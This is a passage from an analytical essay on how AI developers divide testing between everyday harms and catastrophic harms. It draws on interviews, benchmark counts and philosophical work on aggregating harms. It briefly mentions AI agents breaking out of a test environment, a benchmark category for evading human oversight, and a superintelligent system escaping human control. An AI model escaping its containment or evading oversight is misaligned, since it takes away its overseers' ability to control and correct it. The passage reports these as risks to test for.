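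Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. These interviews are the closest thing to direct evidence of why some tests get done and others don't. One person at a company called bias "not a priority right now" and blamed the political climate. The same person said that companies often run evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business figures or satisfies a regulator. Another said companies keep quiet about the environment to avoid looking bad. Others mentioned a lack of staff and good methods. In the published quotations, no interviewee blames biological or cyber testing. Ten interviews can't rule out that testing for catastrophic risks draws attention away from everyday harms, but they suggest that commercial and political pressures would hold back some of this work even if nobody worried about catastrophe.

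The same interviews show that developers do test for some everyday harms. The interviewee who described bias as a low priority said that sensitive content gets very intensive evaluation, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic. Another explained that companies fear for their reputation, and that a toxic reply embarrasses them more than an unequal error rate does. Developers therefore seem to test for harms that could embarrass them in a screenshot, but mostly not for harms that someone would find only by comparing thousands of cases or visiting the people who label the data. Only 8% of developers' reports contained anything about these workers.

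Long conversations with a distressed teenager do not fit neatly into either group. A screenshot of a single bad reply is damaging, but a screenshot does not show dependence that builds over weeks, and such dependence is not among the seven subjects.

### What public benchmarks ask

Another count seems to support the opposite conclusion. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the European Code of Practice lists for assessing systemic risk. They sorted the questions with a language model, which they had first checked against 597 questions labelled by human experts. A question could belong to several categories.

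| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Cyberattacks and weapons together account for 48 questions, or about one in 4,000. Anyone who saw only this table would conclude that catastrophic harms are neglected, rather than everyday ones.

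The large numbers of questions overstate how well these harms are tested, though. Most of the questions about falsehoods come from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and the method treats a wrong answer as a falsehood. A model that gets a law question wrong may just not know the answer. The testing for bias is more serious, but one benchmark, BBQ, supplies about 96% of the questions. Prandi and colleagues point out that it covers nine protected characteristics from a mainly Western point of view. The industry could therefore have tens of thousands of questions on bias and still miss most forms of it.

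The small numbers have a similar problem. The six benchmarks leave out the confidential evaluations that companies run with outside specialists, as Prandi and colleagues acknowledge. They also leave out a SecureBio test, even though both OpenAI and Anthropic have used it, according to the list of benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues compiled from company documents. A count of public questions can't include Anthropic's planning exercises with biologists, or the discovery that OpenAI's agents could break out of a test environment.

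Both studies can be right because they counted different things. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully developers describe a few social impacts, and left out evaluations of subjects such as biosecurity. Prandi and colleagues counted questions that anyone can download. A developer could run the public bias questions, describe them in one vague line of its release report, and spend most of its specialists' time on a biological exercise that it describes only in part. Reuel and colleagues would give it a low score, and its public benchmarks would look heavily tilted towards everyday harms.

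Neither count measures evaluation effort. Suppose a developer runs 58,000 bias questions for $500 of computing and pays specialists $40,000 to work through 100 biological problems. Bias then accounts for more than 99% of the questions but about 1% of the money. These prices are invented, but the real ratio could easily be as lopsided, because a computer can grade a multiple-choice answer while a laboratory trial needs months of human work. Testing the charge of neglect properly would require knowing how much staff time, money and computing each developer spends on each harm category, which no developer appears to publish.

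Even then, a small share of the budget would not prove neglect, because it does not show the marginal benefit of spending more.

### Institutions that changed their remit

The British government's £100 million taskforce, which Lazar and Nelson cite, became the AI Safety Institute at the end of 2023. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

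The change moved the institute away from harms that companies and governments may cause through biased systems, and towards harms that criminals commit. To the critics this looks like confirmation, because a public body dropped work on the kind of harm they think gets too little attention. But the crimes it turned to, including fraud and child abuse, are everyday harms too. The institute has also continued to support work on persuasion, including the experiments with debaters and canvassers.

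In October 2025, however, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and mental-health emergencies other than suicide, to the baseline safety tests it runs on new models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI announced the change in the update that estimated how many users show signs of suicidal intent. The change extends routine testing to more of the teenager's conversation, but it does not make either new subject a Tracked Category.

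OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework only six months earlier, so it both removed and added largely everyday harms within a year. These changes don't look like a steady shift of attention towards catastrophic harms. The two additions could have come from what OpenAI learned by watching its users, which is how "observe and mitigate" is supposed to work.

### A broader definition of AI safety

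How much testing an everyday harm gets may also depend on whether people consider it a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Research on preventing bias, privacy violations and the theft of artists' work then belongs to AI safety as much as research on preventing bioterrorism does.

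Many safety researchers would probably agree with this definition if asked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the same researchers often apply a narrower one in practice, by describing the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems or by treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. Their argument is therefore about which concept people ought to use. They think this matters because a field's boundary affects what researchers read, whom they work with, how they set priorities, and whom politicians invite as experts.

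Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for the broad concept. First, it shows how similar much of the work already is. A tester may use the same kind of benchmark, and the same attempts to get round a model's refusals, to check whether it will write hate speech and whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. Researchers who study a model's internal workings may look for deception or discrimination. Second, people would have to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, instead of ruling some out with an arbitrary distinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect this to reduce harm more effectively. They want researchers on social harms and researchers on catastrophic harms to work together, and both groups to take part in political discussions.

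A developer can judge harms on their merits and still spend most of its testing budget on biology. But the broad concept rules out excluding a harm from the comparison because of its kind. That would be an objection to Google DeepMind's rule that a harm which happens regularly cannot be severe, if a developer used the rule to set its whole testing budget. It is a weaker objection to a separate committee for catastrophic risks, as long as someone above the committee compares its work with everything else.

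Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, also wants a broader field, but one based on the engineering of safe systems, a basis Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider too narrow. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. On this evidence, the research field is already much broader than its public image.

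Kasirzadeh argues that people who will never agree on the probability of extinction, which is hard to estimate, can still agree that a self-driving car should obey the speed limit. She proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation. She answers the objection that fixing today's systems will not help with far more capable ones by arguing that aircraft safety also grew out of decades of small corrections. That history is encouraging only for harms that leave time for correction.

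A broad definition could also let a company hide weak testing of catastrophic harms. Prandi and colleagues warn that an organisation might report extensive safety testing because it used many questions about bias and falsehoods, while leaving whole categories of risk unexamined. A company could equally use one impressive biological exercise to hide years of neglected work on privacy. If companies use one term for all of this testing, they would need to publish what they spent on each category of harm so that outsiders can tell which ones were neglected.

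## Whether many small harms add up to a large one

Anyone who compares kinds of harm by their totals, including by expected harm, assumes that harms to different people add up, so that 40 deaths are 40 times as bad as one. Most people accept this for deaths, but it can give strange results for minor harms. If a chatbot's needless refusals slightly annoy a billion people, the total annoyance could outweigh a suicide, even though each of them loses at most a minute.

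### Headaches and a football match

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, asks whether it could be right to kill one innocent person to spare a vast number of people an hour of mild headache. He argues that people who judge actions only by their outcomes should say yes. If one death is less bad than a million broken legs, and a million broken legs are less bad than ten billion mild headaches, then one death is less bad than the headaches. Someone could avoid this conclusion by claiming that no number of lesser harms is as bad as a death, but Norcross doubts that anyone seriously believes one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everybody in the universe.

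He also thinks most people already accept similar trades. A 50-mile-per-hour national speed limit would very probably save many American lives each year, and higher limits mainly offer convenience. Yet few people think the country is obliged to impose the lower limit. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, adds an argument from risk. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because about five of them would die. It also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a headache for a day. One death is therefore better than five million such headaches.

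An example from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, quoted in Bertram (2006), *Philosophers and the World Cup*, supports the opposite view. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones, a worker in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is crushed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, though the injury will not get worse. To free him, rescuers would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes, and the match will not end for another hour. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. If we add up the harms, however, the answer depends on the number of viewers. If Jones's extra pain is ten million times as bad as missing 15 minutes of football, the rescuers should wait if more than ten million people are watching, as they easily might be.

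### Adding everything

Full aggregation is the view that harms to different people always add up, whatever their size. Headaches and Jones are the main counterexamples.

In AI safety, this view affects the choice of safeguards as well as tests. Suppose a chatbot takes a minute once a year to ask each of its billion users whether they are all right. That uses about 1,900 years of their time, or the remaining lives of roughly 29 teenagers, at 65 years each. If a wasted minute were as bad as a lost minute of life, the developer should drop the question unless it saved about 30 teenagers a year. If a wasted minute is only a hundredth as bad, which is more realistic, the question is worth asking if it saves one teenager every three years. Sensible severity figures therefore remove much of the absurdity, though minutes wasted by enough users could still outweigh any death.

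### Refusing to add

According to the opposite view, no aggregation, we should compare people's claims one at a time and help whoever would suffer most. This explains why the rescuers should free Jones, since no single viewer has as much at stake as he does. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases that are awkward for this view. In the first, from John Taurek, the tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard can reach only one rock. Each swimmer has the same claim, so the view seems to imply that the lifeguard should toss a coin. In the second, based on an example by Derek Parfit, either one person suffers agony for a hundred years or a million people suffer it for a hundred years less a day. The single person would suffer slightly more than anyone else, so the view implies that we should spare that person and leave the million in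 agony.

A developer that followed this view could not rank harms by the number of people they kill. It would have to treat a pandemic with two million deaths as no worse than one suicide, and it could choose at random which to test for.

Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, credits Michael Otsuka with a possible solution. Before anyone knows who the victims will be, everybody may prefer a policy of saving the larger expected number, because it gives each person the best chance of survival. The argument is strongest when people face similar risks. But a suicidal teenager would gain more from self-harm testing than from biological testing, while someone who never uses a chatbot would gain only from biological testing, so they would not agree on a policy.

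### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers want to add up serious harms without letting headaches outweigh a death. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a principle for doing this, which he calls "Aggregate Relevant Claims". It has four main parts:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger if help would improve the person's life more, and if the person would be worse off without it.
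3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
4. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) tests whether a claim is relevant by asking whether a person could rightly put it before a stranger's stronger claim. A person may use her own money to prevent her paraplegia even if the money could have saved a stranger's life, but she may not do so to prevent a headache. Enough cases of paraplegia can therefore outweigh a death, while no number of headaches can.

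The paper also reports a survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% gave both of these answers, 31% said neither harm could ever outweigh a death, and 4% said both could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample is probably unrepresentative even of philosophers, but the result shows that the view appeals to more people than the few who defend it in print.

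Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, found a serious problem with the third part. Suppose preventing ten severe impairments outweighs saving one life, and preventing ten mild impairments outweighs preventing one severe impairment, but mild impairments don't count when a life is at stake. A lifeboat crew can reach either 100 people facing mild impairment or ten facing severe impairment, so it heads for the 100. Then the crew learns that someone in that group is dying. The mild impairments no longer count, and preventing the ten severe impairments outweighs saving the one life, so the crew has to turn round because the group it was going to save also includes a dying person.

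Tomlin also considers a reading on which each claim only has to be strong enough compared with the claims of the other group. This avoids the lifeboat problem but creates others. It can favour saving one person from death and another from mild impairment over saving ten from severe impairment and a billion from mild impairment.

A testing budget can produce a similar reversal. Suppose a developer can prevent either one death or ten severe injuries with January's testing, and either 100 mild injuries or ten severe ones with February's. If it decides about February separately, it prevents the 100 mild injuries. If it plans both months together, the death at stake in January makes the mild injuries irrelevant, so it prevents the severe injuries in February. Joe Horton raises a related objection about making several decisions. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies by rejecting the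 principles of choice over time that the objection relies on.

A developer can avoid this reversal by treating its whole safety budget as one decision. A life is always at stake somewhere in that budget, so mild harms never count, and adding another death does not change which harms count. This approach has a serious drawback, because it rules out spending any of the budget on trivial annoyances, however many users they affect, as long as another month of testing could save a life.

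This view does not justify neglecting everyday harms as a group. A teenager who dies after talking to a chatbot has as strong a claim as someone who dies in a pandemic. Thousands of such deaths count in full, as do injuries and losses serious enough to be weighed against a death. Some harms are hard to classify this way. People might disagree, for example, about whether a woman could rightly stop the spread of fake sexual images of herself instead of saving a stranger's life.

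### Small risks of death

Another problem for limited aggregation is that developers rarely know who will be hurt. In an example from Francis, there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will die, while a hundred Texans face certain death. We can either remove the New Yorkers' risk or save the Texans. Removing the risk saves 800 lives in expectation. But if the strength of a claim shrinks with the probability of harm, each New Yorker's claim may be too weak to count against the Texans' claims, in which case we should save the Texans.

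Francis rejects this reasoning. He asks us to imagine that a lottery will choose 800 of the eight million New Yorkers to die, and that we can save either them or a Californian named Ted. Each New Yorker's risk is again one in ten thousand, so by the same reasoning we should save Ted and let 800 people die. Francis concludes that a small risk of death can still be weighed against a certain death, so the New Yorkers' claims count and together outweigh the Texans' claims.

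Small individual risks should count for everyday deaths as much as for catastrophic ones. If a chatbot causes 1,000 deaths a year among a billion users, each user's average risk is one in a million. A rule that dismissed every claim based on so small a risk would dismiss all 1,000 deaths, along with most of the case for preparing for pandemics.

Some trade between small risks and convenience seems unavoidable. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, points out that people reasonably accept a tiny risk of killing someone when they drive to a shop for popcorn. But if enough people make such trips for long enough, someone will certainly die for something that trivial. Each driver can say that her own trip will almost certainly hurt nobody. A developer with a billion users can't say the same about a setting that puts each of them at a one-in-a-million risk, because it is responsible for the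 combined risk to all of them.

### Priority for the worse off

Voorhoeve's second rule gives more weight to people who would otherwise be worse off. Parfit gives a reason for this in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A patient called Blue faces 100 days of pain, and many others face ten days each. We can prevent either all of Blue's pain or all of the others' pain. Many people would help Blue even if there were far more than ten others.

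Now suppose everyone faces 100 days of pain, and we can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone ten days. Helping only Blue seems clearly wrong here, so the others' pain does seem to add up, even though the first case might suggest otherwise. Parfit argues that Blue had a stronger claim in the first case because she was so much worse off than the others. We can therefore add up harms while giving some of them extra weight.

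Priority for the worse off can change which everyday harms come first. Suppose one kind of fraud takes $5,000 each from 100 pensioners with no other savings, and another takes $100 each from 10,000 people with comfortable incomes. The second takes $1 million, twice as much as the first, but probably does less damage to people's lives because a comfortable household hardly notices losing $100. A developer should therefore measure severity by damage to people's lives instead of by dollars lost. Priority for the worse off then adds more weight to the pensioners' losses because they were worse off to begin with.

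Giving extra weight to harms to the worst off is one way to make sense of the complaint from AI ethics that developers overlook harms to people with little power. The extra weight doesn't always favour everyday harms, because a pandemic may also hit poor people hardest. It is also limited, so enough harm to better-off people can still outweigh harm to the worst off.

### Fifty deaths in one incident

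Under OpenAI's governance document, a harm is catastrophic if a single incident kills more than 50 people or causes at least $1 billion in losses. If ChatGPT contributed to 1,200 suicides in a year, the total would be more than 20 times the threshold for deaths, but no single case would come near it. Similarly, a million separate frauds of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion in total, but none would count as catastrophic.

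The three views on aggregation disagree about when to add up harms, but none treats a death as worse because other people died in the same event. Counting harms per incident therefore needs a different justification, such as the extra damage that harms do when they happen together.

If 1,200 people need intensive care in one week in a city with 200 beds, many will die who would have lived if the cases had been spread evenly over a year, at about 23 a week. This is a strong reason to treat a sudden disaster as more severe than its initial casualties alone would suggest. But a developer can include the additional deaths in its severity estimate and still count deaths that happen separately.

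Large incidents can also destroy institutions. If 1,200 people die in a town of 2,000, the survivors may lose their school, their doctors and most of the people who could rebuild the town. The same number of deaths spread across a large country would devastate 1,200 families but leave its schools and hospitals working. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing. This argument gets stronger as the number of deaths grows, but it is weak at a threshold of 50, because an airliner crash can kill more people than that without threatening any institution except perhaps the airline.

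Counting per incident is also more practical, because an incident has a date and a place, so a regulator can usually establish whether it has crossed a threshold. Linking 1,200 separate suicides to one chatbot would require investigating each death, and many of the results would be uncertain. This makes counting per incident sensible in a law on reporting disasters, but it doesn't settle how a developer should divide its tests. Separate deaths may even need more of the developer's attention, because a disaster brings investigators and journalists, while scattered deaths can continue for years before anyone sees a pattern.

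A developer could keep the threshold for single incidents and add another for the total harm that one model or one fault causes in a year. If the yearly threshold were 50 deaths, the 1,200 suicides would exceed it. The developer would still have to estimate how many of them the chatbot caused, but it could use statistics on its users without proving the cause of each death.

### Ranking by severity first

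The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer companies another way to set priorities. They ask companies to address all their harmful effects on human rights. A company that cannot act on everything at once should start with the most severe effects, or with those that delay would make impossible to remedy. Severity depends on three things:

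1. Scale, meaning how grave the harm is.
2. Scope, meaning how many people it affects.
3. Irremediability, meaning how far it is impossible to restore the victims to at least the position they were in before.

Likelihood matters too, but less than severity, and a low probability does not cancel out high severity. The next table applies this rule, along with expected harm and limited aggregation, to three invented harms. It compares money with deaths at $20 million per death, the rate implied by OpenAI's lower threshold.

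| Harm | Expected harm a year, in deaths | Rank by expected harm | Rank by limited aggregation | Rank by the UN principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billing fault takes $10 each from 100 million users every year | 50 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A chatbot contributes to 40 separate suicides every year | 40 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| A 1 in 5 million chance each year of a pandemic that kills two million | 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

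Each rule puts a different harm first. Expected harm adds up all the $10 losses, while limited aggregation leaves them out because they are trivial beside a death. The UN principles put the pandemic ahead of the suicides because the deaths are equally grave and final, but the pandemic affects far more people. Ranking the billing fault last takes some judgement, because the fault affects the most people and the principles have no formula for combining the three factors. But the company could refund the money, and it is doubtful that a $10 loss violates anyone's human rights.

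Critics who want companies to take present harms more seriously may therefore find that the UN principles sometimes put catastrophic harms first. Putting severity first makes sense when a company might otherwise dismiss a grave danger because it is unlikely. But the principles set no probability below which a company may ignore a harm. In the example, the pandemic comes first even though its expected toll is a hundredth of that from the suicides.

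### When lesser harms weaken institutions

Lesser harms can also combine to cause a larger one. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative routes to an AI catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe results from an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken political and economic institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have survived.

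Whether small harms can cause a large one is a separate question from whether they add up to one. Even someone who refuses to add harms together should care if millions of small ones lead to a disaster that kills people. This possibility makes it risky to dismiss small harms because each is trivial to its victim. A false news story may do almost no harm to any one reader, but millions of them could make it hard for a country to agree on who won an election.

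Suppose a police force can investigate 100,000 fraud cases a year. At 90,000 cases a year, one more fraud mainly hurts its victim. At 110,000, the backlog grows by 10,000 cases a year, and after ten years a new victim has to wait a year for an investigation. By then, criminals may be less afraid of being caught and victims may have stopped reporting, so each new fraud makes later ones more likely. Multiplying the number of frauds by the average loss from earlier years would miss this damage.

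The example shows how institutions could fail, but not that AI is causing them to. Many of the experts in the Delphi study chose disinformation or the centralisation of power as a top concern, but their worry is not evidence that institutions are declining. Better evidence would come from places that adopted similar AI tools at different times. If the theory is right, court backlogs, unsolved frauds or distrust of news should rise soon after the tools spread in each place, and rise less in similar places that do not yet have them.

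Researchers would also need to show that the pressures make each other worse. For example, a rise in fraud might do more damage to a police force already dealing with a flood of fake evidence. Another clue could be courts taking longer to clear their backlogs after each similar surge in cases, which may mean they are losing the capacity to absorb shocks. Stable recovery times would count against the theory, as would evidence that institutions adapt, such as banks improving their checks as quickly as scams improve. None of this would be easy to establish, because budget cuts and political conflict can weaken the same institutions.

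Before release, a developer can measure how readily its model writes convincing scams or invents evidence, and how much easier a new version makes either task. But it can't tell from these tests how close a court or a police force is to failing, because that depends on the combined effect of every developer's models and on much else. To judge that, it would need data from the institutions themselves.
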